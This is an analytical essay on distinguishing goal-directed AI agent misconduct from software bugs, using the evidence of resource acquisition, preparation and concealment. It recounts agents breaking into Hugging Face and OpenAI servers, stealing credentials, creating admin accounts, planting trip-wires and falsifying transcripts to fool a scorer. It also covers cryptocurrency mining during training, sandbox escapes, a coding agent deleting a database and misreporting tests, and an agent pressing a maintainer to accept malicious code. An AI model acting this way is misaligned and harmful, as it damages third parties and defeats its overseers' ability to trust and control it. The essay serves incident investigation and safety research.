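On July 11, OpenAI's agents found three weaknesses in the same group of Hugging Face servers in less than 12 hours. The first exposed confidential settings, the second leaked part of a server's memory, and the third let the agents run their own commands. A malfunction might hit one of these by chance, but it would be very hard to explain how it could move from one to the next and get further into the same machines each time.

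The agents' attempts to fool the scorer varied even more. According to METR, the main coordinator needed to make an agent's flag look legitimately won and to hide that the agent had already seen it. Replacing the target program would achieve only the first, while altering past records or tampering with the scoring might achieve both. These projects involved different systems and skills, and their most obvious similarity was that each might help an agent pass.

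Repeatedly reaching the same outcome is weaker evidence of a goal when many routes would lead there anyway. A marble reaches the bottom of a bowl from any starting point, and confused agents may all end up at the same website because their instructions mention it. Suppose a confused agent is equally likely to end up at any of 20 systems. The chance that five separate runs all reach one particular system is about one in three million. If the instructions lead half of all confused runs to that system, the chance is about 3%.

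The runs also need to be independent, and the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were not. In a random sample of 30 runs, METR found that nine had at some point received assignments that could be traced back to the main coordinator. Statisticians have a standard correction for observations that influence each other:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of observations and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. With an invented correlation of only 0.1, 700 agents provide about as much evidence as ten independent ones.

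A few earlier cases may be stronger evidence than the hundreds in July, because the agents probably had less influence on one another, though a message board already existed in May. On May 13, an agent in training needed a missing protein file and couldn't find it through ordinary searches. It reasoned that its exercise might have come from Hugging Face, and searched there using a login token that someone had accidentally made public. Agents doing other work did much the same on May 26. These agents may have shared a good guess about where such files are usually kept, so the fact that they all went to Hugging Face is better evidence that they wanted the files than that they were hostile to the company.

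Copies of one model can also share a false belief. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after being told they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had in fact connected them to the internet. If every copy believes what it is told, they may all attack a real company without meaning to, so consistent attacks don't show that the model wants to do harm. To test this explanation, Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm. The false belief therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless the model still wasn't convinced that the systems were real.

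## Does acquiring resources beyond the task rule out a bug?

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro warned that a carelessly designed chess-playing robot might break into other machines, copy itself and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things without being programmed to, because more computing power would help it win more games. If Omohundro is right, an AI system that gathers money, processors or passwords that its task doesn't call for is behaving as a system with a goal would. But broken software also routinely takes far more than it needs.

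### Why most goals call for resources

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with many final goals in many situations. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. A system trying to cure a disease and a system trying to win at chess can both use another thousand processors. A password to a company's servers also serves many goals, such as stealing the company's data, destroying that data or running a program on the servers.

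Because resources help with most goals, acquiring them suggests that a system has some goal but gives little evidence of which one.

Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues turned part of the argument into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They define the power of a position as how well an agent that starts there could do, on average, across many possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E_R[ V*_R(s) − R(s) ]

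R is a reward function, which represents a goal by giving each state of the world a value. V*_R(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onward, when each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number between 0 and 1. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't change. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step. E_R averages over the possible goals.

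Suppose an agent stands between two doors. The left door leads to a corridor with one room, the right door leads to a hall with three rooms, and the agent will stay permanently in whichever room it enters. If each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the corridor has a power of 0.5, the average reward of a single room, and the hall has a power of 0.75, the average reward of the best of three. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four rooms in 24 ways, each representing a different goal. In 18 of them, the best room is behind the right door, so three-quarters of these goals give a patient agent a reason to go right, even though none of them rewards being in the hall itself.

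The theorem extends this to environments with a similar symmetry, where one option leads to an equivalent of everything the other leads to, and possibly more. If we shuffle any goal's rewards among the states in every possible way, the option with more possibilities is at least as good as the other for at least half of the resulting goals.

The theorem falls well short of proving that AI systems will seize resources. It assumes optimal behavior and a fully known environment, and neither condition holds for any trained model. It also counts all the shuffled goals equally, whereas training favors particular goals, which could be among the minority for which the result doesn't hold. Turner has since criticized the paper's focus on optimal behavior, and his 2022 follow-up with Prasad Tadepalli extended the results to many decision-makers that are not optimal. Both papers bear only on the numerator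 of the likelihood ratio. They give investigators a reason to expect a system with a goal to acquire resources, but no information about how often broken systems do the same.

The best-known objection to this argument is in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), where Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued that animals compete for survival and dominance because they evolved to, and that machines, which did not evolve, need not have the same drives. Stuart Russell replied that a robot told to fetch coffee needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's off. LeCun thought competent engineers would prevent this by adding terms to the robot's objective.

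The Hugging Face intrusion supports Russell, at least on his claim that an AI needs no special drive to acquire resources. Nobody gave OpenAI's agents a drive to collect passwords, but they did so because they expected the passwords to help with a test. However, training had sometimes rewarded the agents for probing forbidden systems, so habit may have played a part.

A more practical objection is that most tasks are small. A robot fetching one cup of coffee has little use for a second kitchen, and acquiring one takes time. Bostrom answers that even an agent with a limited goal can use extra resources to become more certain that it has succeeded. That may be true of an ideal reasoner with unlimited time, but real agents have budgets and usually submit their work once it seems finished. We should expect them to seek more resources mainly when they don't have enough to finish the task, as OpenAI's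 agents did with tasks they couldn't solve.

### Faults that take without using

A program with a memory leak keeps requesting memory and never releases it. For example, it might set aside space for each visitor to a website and fail to free that space when the visitor leaves. Its memory use grows for hours or weeks until other programs start to fail, though nothing reads most of what it has stored. A leak can even look like a response to an obstacle. In AWS's account of an outage on October 22, 2012, engineers had replaced a failed server that collected monitoring data, but some storage machines never received the new server's address. A reporting program on those machines kept trying to contact the old server, and its repeated attempts slowly used up the machines' memory until many of them could no longer serve customers.

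Autoscaling software rents more machines when work increases. Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing groups of machines, applies this rule and rounds up:

new number of machines = current number × (measured load ÷ target load)

With a target of 50% and ten machines running at 100%, the rule raises the count to 20. This works if the new machines share the load. But every machine might run at 100% however many there are, for example because each one is stuck resending requests to a broken database. The extra machines then only repeat the work that caused the overload, and the rule raises the count to 40, then 80, then 160. The growth stops when it reaches a preset limit or when someone sees the bill.

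Programs that do nothing but copy themselves can grow even faster. If a program starts a second copy of itself and every copy keeps doing the same, 15 rounds of doubling produce 32,768 copies, about as many processes as Linux machines traditionally allowed. The machine may stop responding long before then.

Copying can be both deliberate and faulty. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread across the early internet by breaking into machines. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris set it to stay anyway one time in seven, so that administrators couldn't keep it out by faking a copy. This rate was far too high, and machines filled up with copies until they were unusable. Morris designed the program to spread, but apparently didn't intend it to overload machines. An investigator would have been right to blame the overload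 on a bug, but that bug didn't explain the break-ins.

Taking passwords doesn't entirely rule out a fault, although it differs from leaks and runaway scaling, which take more of something the program already had permission to use. A backup program with the wrong settings may copy a folder of passwords along with everything else, and a crash reporter may send a machine's confidential settings to an outside server.

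### Selection, storage and use

These faults suggest that a resource's general usefulness is the weakest evidence of a goal, since memory and processors are useful for almost anything and faults consume them constantly. Usefulness becomes informative when a system acquires something useful that is hard to get, even though useless things are easier to get. A fault takes whatever it reaches, but a system with a goal has a reason to pass over ten thousand worthless files for one password.

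A system that selects resources, for instance by testing what it finds and keeping only what works, gives stronger evidence of a goal than one that only acquires them. Storing or sharing a resource adds some evidence, because there is little reason to keep something one doesn't expect to need, although backup programs store everything. Later use is usually the best evidence, especially if the system does something it could not have done without the resource.

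| Fault | Useful for many ends? | Selected? | Stored or shared? | Later used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory leak | Yes | No | Held but not shared | No |
| Runaway autoscaling | Yes | No, a fixed rule adds machines | No | Only for the work that caused the overload |
| Self-copying program | Yes | No | No | Only to make more copies |
| Overbroad backup | Yes, if it includes passwords | No, it copies everything | Stored | Not by the program |

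### ROME

The best-known case of an AI system apparently acquiring resources for no assigned purpose is the agent ROME, which its developers found using their training processors to mine cryptocurrency. *Let It Flow*, a long technical report on building and training agents, covers the episode in a few paragraphs. The developers were training ROME with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score.

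The team training ROME discovered the agent's behavior through firewall alerts from Alibaba Cloud, which managed the team's firewall. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform long calculations to earn digital money. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or break-in. The violations recurred across several training runs with no clear pattern in time, and the team dropped that suspicion after tracing them to episodes in which the agent was running code. The model's logs showed the agent initiating the steps that led to the traffic.

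The team found the agent's connection to an outside machine even more striking than the mining. Someone at the other end could have used that connection to send commands back in, past a firewall that blocks only incoming connections.

The match with specific episodes is good evidence against an attacker working independently of the agent, but its strength depends on numbers the team doesn't give. If agents were running code on those servers nearly all the time, almost any traffic would have coincided with some episode. If the traffic appeared in only a handful of episodes out of thousands and always stopped when they ended, coincidence is very unlikely.

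The account also includes no logs, dates or count of the incidents, and none of the agent's reasoning. It omits how much the agent mined, where the proceeds went and whether anyone used the outside connection. These gaps matter because an ordinary explanation would fit much of the published evidence. Criminals hide mining programs in free software packages, and programming agents install packages all the time. If ROME installed a package with a hidden miner, the logs would still show the agent starting the step that led to the mining. The payment address could help settle whether the agent chose to mine. An address that security companies had already linked to criminals would point to a malicious package, whereas an account the agent had set up would be strong evidence of a choice.

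The team calls these actions "instrumental side effects", which is puzzling. Under the definition of intention that Ward and colleagues use, an agent intends the means to its ends but not the side effects, so the mining could not have been both a means and a side effect. It is also hard to see what the mining would have been a means to, since cryptocurrency doesn't help a program pass its tests.

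Unlike a memory leak, which holds memory without using it, the cryptocurrency mining used the processors it occupied. That makes a simple bug unlikely and suggests that someone or something was trying to make money. The evidence that ROME itself wanted the money is much weaker.

### What OpenAI's agents gathered

The records from the Hugging Face intrusion are much fuller. On the morning of July 10, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. By OpenAI's account, the agent confirmed that the accounts had permission to write to the platform before it posted the credentials on the message board for other agents. This check is better evidence of a goal than the number of credentials. A faulty program could have copied all 14 along with everything else in the dataset, but a malfunction would not explain checking what access they gave. METR traced both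 the discovery and the first successful attack on a Hugging Face server to the same agent. The attack came about 19 hours later and began with a dataset upload, which requires write permission.

Other agents then used what the first ones had found. One running on GPT-5.6 used a Hugging Face server's credential from the message board to read ten protected rows of a test dataset. On the evening of July 11, agents extracted a key to the private network that Hugging Face's staff use to reach internal systems. Nearly 27 hours later, agents used the key to connect a machine they controlled to that network, then downloaded source code. A leak or an autoscaler would not take a resource from one system and use it to gain access to another.

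The agents also took many things they had no obvious use for. By the afternoon of July 12, they held database credentials, several kinds of access token for Hugging Face's messaging system, and dozens of keys to other companies' services. In the renewed break-in at OpenAI on July 19, agents read 956 secrets from a service that stores passwords and keys. They had to steal other credentials to reach that store, but reading all of it is closer to what a misconfigured backup program would do. The 956 secrets are therefore weaker evidence than the 14 credentials that the agents chose what to take.

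In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on OpenAI's own systems, not Hugging Face's. A single unauthorized administrator account is hard to explain as a malfunction, because creating one usually takes privileges that ordinary programs don't have. The other 21 add less evidence against a malfunction. If all the accounts were on the same system, one would have given the agents about as much control as 22. The agents may have wanted spares, but each may also have created its own without knowing about the rest, or a script may have tried again after receiving no confirmation. OpenAI doesn't report when agents created each account or how many they used.

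It can also be unclear whether an agent stored something or just left it behind. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. This shows that the later agents recognized how the material could be used, but not that the earlier ones had kept it for them.

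The agents lacked permission to take most of these resources, but much of what they took served the task as they understood it. For example, they sought the credentials to learn how the scorer worked. Mining cryptocurrency, by contrast, had no apparent connection to ROME's tasks. Only acquisition that seems unrelated to the task suggests that an agent has an aim of its own.

### Claude in a weakened sandbox

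Anthropic has measured how often its models take things they need but aren't supposed to have. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which Claude gets routine tasks in sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses. Something outside each sandbox would help Claude finish the task.

Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The Mythos 5.2 figure is also relevant to people who use Fable 5.2, which is generally available and has the same underlying model (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

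O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, which seems to conflict with the figures above. The higher figure probably includes every time a model got out, and the lower one only the times it went on to use what it found there. If both come from the same test, Mythos 5.2 used what it found in between a tenth and a sixth of the cases where it got out. An investigator who treated every exit from a sandbox as the start of an attack would then be wrong most of the time.

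Some of the excursions may also have come from confusion about where the boundary was. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tested simple remedies, including describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, and these cut the rate of reaching outside by up to 96%. A model that stays inside once it knows the rules was probably not determined to get out, but it may still have been pursuing its task when it left.

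Low rates in tests don't guarantee low rates elsewhere. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, the model between the two Mythos versions above, Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity. A model may also behave better when it suspects a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic's analysis of a separate set of audit transcripts linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

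The resources outside the sandbox were there to help with the task, so even the 39% for Mythos 5 is not evidence that the model was collecting resources for its own purposes. A better test would place within the model's reach a credential that is valuable in general but useless for the assigned work. A model pursuing only the task would have no reason to take it. If a model took it anyway, researchers could check whether it discarded the credential, kept it or tried it on another system.

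## Do actions that only make sense as preparation rule out a bug?

Preparation is strong evidence against an accidental fault, which would produce it only by coincidence. If a system does something that is useless now but needed later, someone or something probably planned ahead. This doesn't rule out an ordinary program following a routine, though, because the engineer who wrote the routine may have done the planning.

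The argument depends on how unlikely a fault is to produce the same actions by chance. Suppose, in an invented example, that an attack works only if three server settings each have one particular value out of 50. A fault that changed the settings at random would get all three right about once in 125,000 tries (50³), while an attacker who knew what the attack required would get them right nearly every time.

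Preparation can also suggest what the goal was. Three settings that are useful for only one attack suggest that this attack was the goal, whereas a stolen password could serve many goals.

### Attacks that stop early

Evidence of preparation matters most when an attack fails or someone stops it, because there may be no stolen data or damaged machines to show what the intruder wanted. Investigators also can't check whether the activity would have ended once the intruder succeeded.

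OpenAI's responders were in this position on June 27, when a monitoring tool reported the port sweep. If they had searched the Artifactory server that day, they could have found two administrator accounts that agents had created the evening before. They could also have found an add-on program that agents had downloaded but, as far as OpenAI's records show, did not run until June 29. The server was still working normally. Whether the responders stopped the test would have depended on what they thought the accounts and the program were for.

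### The law of attempt

Courts face the same problem when police arrest someone before a crime is complete. They can't observe intent, so they usually infer it from circumstantial evidence, as *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay) points out. *Proximity in Criminal Attempts*, a New Zealand law review note, traces the modern rule on attempts to an English case of 1855. The court held that acts "immediately connected" with a crime are attempts and acts "remotely leading towards" it are not, but it didn't explain how to tell the two apart.

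John Salmond, a New Zealand judge, proposed a clearer rule in a 1902 textbook and applied it in King v. Barker in 1924. According to the New Zealand Herald (1924), Barker had written to a boy and gone to meet him. The boy's father had seen the letter, and a detective and a policeman stopped Barker at the meeting. He later admitted intending to commit an offense, but his lawyer argued that intention alone is not a crime. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for attempted indecent assault, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Court of Appeal* (1924).

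Under Salmond's **unequivocality test**, an act must itself "declare and proclaim the guilty purpose" to count as a criminal attempt. A confession cannot turn an innocent-looking act into an attempt. An investigator who has only logs is in a similar position, because they must infer purpose from the recorded actions.

The standard objection is that almost no act is unequivocal by itself. In one case, a man climbed into someone else's car and admitted that he had meant to steal the battery. He was not guilty of attempted theft, because people also climb into cars for innocent reasons. The New Zealand case *Campbell and Bradley v Ward* (1955) summarized the rule that an equivocal act could not support a conviction. In 1936, a court had reached a similar result for an elderly man who invited a child into his hut, despite conclusive evidence of his criminal intention. When *Proximity in Criminal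 Attempts* appeared, a bill before New Zealand's Parliament proposed to drop the requirement that the act be unequivocal.

The objection is less serious for someone trying to tell a goal from a malfunction. A man who climbs into a car may want the battery, the whole car or shelter from the rain, but he clearly has some purpose. With software, it is often unclear whether there is a purpose at all, as well as what it might be.

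The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute completed in 1962 as a model for state laws, uses a less demanding standard. A person is guilty of an attempt if they intentionally take a **substantial step** toward a crime, and a step is substantial only if it is "strongly corroborative" of criminal intent. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Part I. Criminal Attempt*, which includes the commentary on a state law derived largely from the Code, gives examples such as following the intended victim, scouting the place, and possessing materials that serve no lawful purpose in the circumstances. The Code accepts a lower likelihood ratio than Salmond, who required an act that innocent people almost never perform, and lets other evidence make up the difference.

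A suspicious step can be nearly useless as evidence in some circumstances. The June 27 port sweep was a form of scouting, but the agents that ran it had been assigned to attack software. Possession can be just as ambiguous. In 2005 a Hawaii appeals court found too little evidence that a defendant who possessed methamphetamine had taken a substantial step toward distributing it, because nothing showed that the defendant had negotiated, offered or agreed to distribute it.

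Under Salmond's test, courts had to disregard confessions. An investigator with an agent's transcript has no reason to disregard a plan written in it, but the plan needs support from what the agent did, just as a confession needs support from other evidence. In 2003 a Hawaii appeals court reversed a conviction for attempted sexual assault because the defendant's confession was the only evidence that the crime had occurred.

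Two of the Code's other rules suit failed AI attacks. Courts must consider what the defendant has already done, not how much remained, so an attack can be good evidence of a goal even if it was far from succeeding. A mistaken plan also counts as an attempt. Someone who shoots a tree stump, believing it is a living person, is guilty of attempted murder.

### Software that prepares by design

Much ordinary software does things before anyone needs them. A cache keeps copies of files in case someone asks for them again. Prefetching software retrieves data nobody has asked for yet. For example, a web browser may load a page the user will probably open next. The user may never need much of this data, so in a log, prefetching can look like an intruder collecting files for later.

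Scheduled jobs often have stages that are hours apart. A backup program might reserve storage in the evening, create a temporary account at midnight and copy files at 3 a.m. If it fails at 1 a.m., investigators will find only the preparation.

An interrupted installation can look even more like an unfinished attack. Before downloading a program, an installer might create an account, give it administrator rights and set the program to start with the machine. If the download then fails, the machine is left with an administrator account and an instruction to start a program that isn't there.

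These routines are consistent with the argument from preparation, because an engineer did foresee the later stage. But they make the one-in-125,000 calculation irrelevant, since an installer gets every setting right each time. Investigators can usually check for such a routine by reading the program's documentation or by running the program on another machine to see whether it leaves the same traces. If no installed program prepares for that stage, a routine becomes a much less likely explanation.

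A confused agent is harder to check for. It might set up one approach, forget about it and start another, leaving half-finished work that no manual describes. The agent made each piece for a reason, but together the pieces don't form a plan.

### Five steps in the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents left traces of several kinds of preparation, some on OpenAI's own systems and some on Hugging Face's. An investigator could learn much more from some of these traces alone than from others.

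At 20:15 UTC on June 26, agents obtained an administrator credential for Artifactory, and by 20:37 they had created two administrator accounts. The credential already gave them administrator powers, so the accounts would help mainly if it expired or someone revoked it. From the accounts alone, an investigator could conclude that whatever created them had high privileges and may have wanted to keep them. An interrupted installation could also have left such accounts. The record of the preceding minutes would rule that out, because the agents had gained access with a forged credential, which an installer wouldn't use.

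Finding no such accounts would not have shown that the agents had no further plans. On July 19, agents could make new administrator credentials at will, so they didn't need to leave anything on the server to keep their access, as OpenAI notes.

**A tested method of access.** At 03:06 on July 13, agents confirmed that they could run their own commands on OpenAI's rebuilt Artifactory server and put the necessary files in place. They didn't use this access until 08:46. Security scanners also check for weaknesses without exploiting them, so the check alone would show only that something had looked for the weakness. The files are better evidence of an attack, because a scanner doesn't usually leave a working attack on the server. If OpenAI had shut the server down at 04:00, the files might have been the only sign that an attack was coming.

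The delay alone is weak evidence against a bug, since a scheduled job can also wait for hours. OpenAI's records show that the agents were waiting for a signal from another agent, but someone reading the server's log might not have been able to tell. Preparation also doesn't always involve a long wait. On July 11, agents went from preparing their first command on a Hugging Face machine to running it in only 36 minutes.

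The program that agents installed on Hugging Face's machines on July 11 fetched its commands from a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site and put the results there. If the agents had known in advance everything they wanted the machines to do, they could have written it into the program. An investigator could therefore conclude from this remote-control channel alone that someone expected to make further decisions later. But companies also use such channels to manage their own machines, so the investigator would need to know who could write the commands. It would be very odd for a company to let its production machines take commands from a public dataset that outsiders controlled.

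The channel began returning results that same evening, so it was not purely preparation. An investigator who found it before any results came back would have had to rely on its design.

The scorer ran only after agents had submitted their answers and stopped. To learn about it, some agents left behind scripts that would post an alert to the message board when a process opened the file containing the flag. METR calls these scripts "trip-wires". One agent reasoned that it would never see the result but that helping the others would be altruistic.

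A script that is still running after its agent has stopped is usually one the agent forgot to turn off. That explanation becomes unlikely if the investigator reads the script and finds that it sends an alert when a certain file is opened, and knows that the scorer will open that file. The agent would no longer be running to receive the alert, which also suggests that the alert was meant for someone else.

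The agents set off several early trip-wires by touching the file themselves, and had to apologize to the board. An investigator who saw only these false alarms could have correctly called them malfunctions but missed that the scripts had a purpose. Early on July 11, one trip-wire finally showed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

**A substituted software image.** An image is a packaged copy of a program with everything it needs to run. Starting on July 9, agents tried to get Artifactory's cache to store their own image under a trusted image's name. The goal was for a target program to restart from their image, which would give them control of it and let them complete their task. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any workload ran the image.

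Caches sometimes store the wrong file under the right name, so the mismatch alone would be weak evidence of an attack. An investigator could learn more from the image's contents. A faulty cache is likely to supply an existing file in the wrong place, such as an old version of the same program, but it won't produce a new version that gives an outsider control.

Agents also maintained images like this one. METR found that when a replacement image disappeared from a cache, another agent tested its own copy, announced a countdown so that others could object, and then uploaded the copy. A cache that had only lost a file would have fetched the genuine one again.

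METR thinks the plan may have been completely unfounded, because the target programs might never have been loaded from that cache. In that case the image was not needed for any later stage, and an investigator who knew how OpenAI's systems worked might dismiss it as junk. It is better to apply the rule about the tree stump, under which the image is evidence of a goal because of what the agents believed it would do.

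### Hindsight

Once investigators know how an incident ended, earlier events can start to look like steps toward it. This mistake is easier to make with a long log. Suppose a log contains 200 events unrelated to the attack, and each has a 2% chance of resembling preparation for it. The chance that at least one will is 98%, and the chance that at least three will, which is enough to suggest a plan, is about 76%.

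An action with an immediate purpose can look like preparation in hindsight. The file left over from a failed attempt to get online on May 8 could look like the start of the message board, and the relay that agents set up on Hugging Face's site on May 26 looks even more like preparation for July. According to OpenAI's timeline, the relay first worked at 20:53, and at 20:54 agents used it to search for a file they had been trying to download. They may have built it for that search, so there is no need to suppose that they built it for an attack six weeks later.

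The recorded order of events can rule out some supposed preparations, because a step can't prepare for something that has already happened. Small time differences are less reliable, especially when the records come from several machines. METR reconstructed the times for the transcripts and checked them against exact times for 20 actions. An error of a few minutes wouldn't matter for the five-hour wait on July 13, but it could reverse the apparent order of two actions a minute apart.

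Investigators can also ask whether the later step could have happened without the earlier one. By this test, the administrator accounts of June 26 were not preparation for the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had replaced the server before the break-in began. On July 13, however, each step required the result of the one before. Agents used the method they had tested to steal a signing key, used the key to forge an administrator credential, and within half an hour were using it to list the server's users and permissions.

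A later action's dependence on an earlier one doesn't prove that anyone planned the whole sequence, because the later action may use something left behind by chance. On July 19, for example, agents reused leftover key material.

The counterfactual test can help here. We can use it to consider whether the preparation would have happened if the later stage had been unnecessary or impossible. The behavior of the agent that invented the trip-wires partly answers this. It had prepared an ambitious trip-wire for its own submission, but deleted it minutes before submitting because it concluded that the agents already had good enough evidence that their flags were correct, and that more information was no longer worth the risk to its own task. Leftovers from a failed installation would have stayed in place whatever the agents had learned.

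The agents themselves made errors by seeing patterns in unrelated events. Their machines sometimes reset without warning. After a wave of resets on July 9, one agent announced that the resets were periodic and told others to have replacement images ready for the next wave, but its prediction was wrong. Another agent later calculated an interval from just two waves and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but no resets came when it expected them.

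Those mistakes were easy to detect because the agents had made their predictions in advance. Investigators can test their own theories in a similar way, by giving an analyst who doesn't know how the incident ended the log only up to the suspected preparation and asking what is likely to happen next. If the analyst correctly names the next stage, hindsight can't explain the correct answer. Someone who saw the records for July 13 up to 04:00 would probably have predicted an attack on Artifactory. Someone who saw the stray file of May 8 would have been much less likely to predict a message board.

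## Does concealment rule out a bug, and can an attack pass for one?

A system that hides its actions behaves differently depending on what an observer would learn. Very few faults cause this, since a broken program usually leaves the same traces whether or not anyone will read them. Concealment is therefore stronger evidence of a goal than persistence or adaptation, but investigators first have to show that the system was hiding something. Often they have only a missing record or a false statement, and malfunctions commonly produce both.

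Selective loss is the best sign that someone removed records on purpose, but a fault can also cause it. Suppose a log had 100 entries, five of which recorded an intruder's actions, and a backup copy shows that exactly those five are missing. A fault that erased five entries at random would erase those five about once in 75 million times. Faults seldom erase entries at random, though. If the intruder's five entries were consecutive and a crash erased five in a row, the gap could fall in only 96 places, so the chance of losing exactly those five is about 1%. If the harmful action itself caused the crash, the missing entries will very often be the ones investigators most want to see.

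### Records that disappear by themselves

Most systems delete or overwrite old logs once they reach a certain age or size, so the logs of a break-in may be gone if nobody notices it for months. A burst of activity fills a log faster, which can push out entries from the hours just before an incident. Many programs also keep their latest entries in memory before saving them, and a crash destroys whatever they haven't saved.

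Some software is designed to strip passwords and access tokens from logs so that nobody can steal them. This leaves blanks where someone investigating a credential theft would look. Investigators can check whether entries about ordinary users have the same blanks.

Many of the OpenAI transcripts had gaps with an apparently innocent cause. When the container (the packaged environment in which an agent worked) reset, the agent's recent transcript disappeared and its memory returned to an earlier state, but messages it had already posted on the board survived. METR estimates that resets erased 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Two of the 100 messages METR traced came from such a gap. One agent wrote both, and in its later reasoning it mentioned seeing messages it didn't remember sending. An investigator who found those messages but no record of the agent writing them might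 easily have accused it of deleting the evidence.

The resets came in waves, which suggests a cause outside any one agent. However, some agents wanted a reset because it would erase the evidence that they had seen their flag too early. METR found no sign that any of them succeeded, although a successful attempt would have erased part of its own record. METR also saw weak circumstantial evidence that agents had set off some of the resets by tampering with their environments. It doubts that agents ever used resets to hide anything, mainly because they had a long history of failing to trigger or predict them. Much of that history was on the message board, where resets couldn't erase it. When a record has a gap, a second record kept somewhere else is usually the best way to find out what happened during it.

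### False reports

Language models often say false things with no plan to mislead anyone, even though a false statement looks more deliberate than a missing record. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted the application's live database, even though Lemkin had told it not to change anything. It then said the data could not be restored, but Replit's restore function worked when Lemkin tried it. By Lemkin's account, the agent had also filled a database with invented people and given false reports about its tests.

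The agent's claim about restoring the data was probably an error. It would have been a poor cover-up, since the agent had admitted the deletion and the claim made the damage sound worse. The agent may have guessed about a function it had never checked. The invented people and false test reports are more suspicious because they made its work look better than it was. But a model may fill an empty table with plausible names because finished tables usually contain them.

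To distinguish error from deceit, investigators need to know what information the agent had before it made each statement. If it had just received a failed test result and reported that the test passed, missing information can't explain the false report, though a misreading still could. The agent's own account is much less useful. It told Lemkin that it had panicked, but a model asked to explain a mistake can produce a human-sounding motive whether or not anything like it was involved.

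It can also help to check whether the errors favor the agent. If honest mistakes were equally likely to make an agent look good or bad, ten false statements would all make it look good only about once in 1,000 times. But training that rewards reports of success could bias a model's mistakes toward claiming success, and then ten errors in its favor would be much less surprising.

### Falsified transcripts

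Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records on purpose. At least 96 of the transcripts METR examined, about 7%, contained tool records that agents had altered to misrepresent what happened. The cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". A logging fault could lose or garble a result, but it would be very unlikely to replace it with a word that means a test of faked output.

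The agents were trying to make it look as though they had captured their flags legitimately. In the cases METR saw, their written reasoning about altering transcripts was always about the automated scorer, never about people. They also left that reasoning where anyone with the full transcript could read their plans. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that the agents may have learned not to guard against a scorer reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries not to train its models on it. An agent trying to fool a human investigator would have had good reason to hide its reasoning too.

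The agents showed a few weak signs of hiding from people. One agent proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and labeled it temporary network diagnostics, which made the attack look like routine maintenance.

Clumsy falsifications are the easiest to find, so METR can't rule out that it missed better ones. It points out, though, that the agents would have had to improve a great deal to get from obvious tests to falsification that left no trace, and that some cases of intermediate quality should have turned up. This argument is reasonable here because the agents developed their methods step by step and shared them on the board. It would be weaker for a model that could already falsify records well when the incident began.

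Concealment can be purposeful even when it is unlikely to work, so a goal-directed agent may keep hiding evidence in a counterfactual test where hiding it can't help. Some agents deleted logs within their reach just in case it helped, even though they reasoned that the scorer probably used a different copy.

Reruns would allow a cleaner test, because a developer can change who seems to be watching. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) uses controlled reruns to study how the Hugging Face incident started. As in the incident, agents that couldn't finish their task asked for help on a channel nobody had assigned to them. When the configuration listed a software mirror instead of the message board, none of 70 agents posted anything. To test for concealment, researchers could tell half the agents that a person would read their transcripts and the other half that only a program would,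 then compare how often each group altered its transcripts.

### Invented people

In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent tried to deceive people. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models in July 2026. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused harm.

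The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. Gooding explains in *UK Cyber Test* that the agent searched the internet for terms from the fictional scenario and found a real software project whose developers had nothing to do with the test. The agent wrongly concluded that compromising the project would get it into the simulated network, so it submitted a bug fix with malicious code hidden inside and pressed the project's maintainer to accept it.

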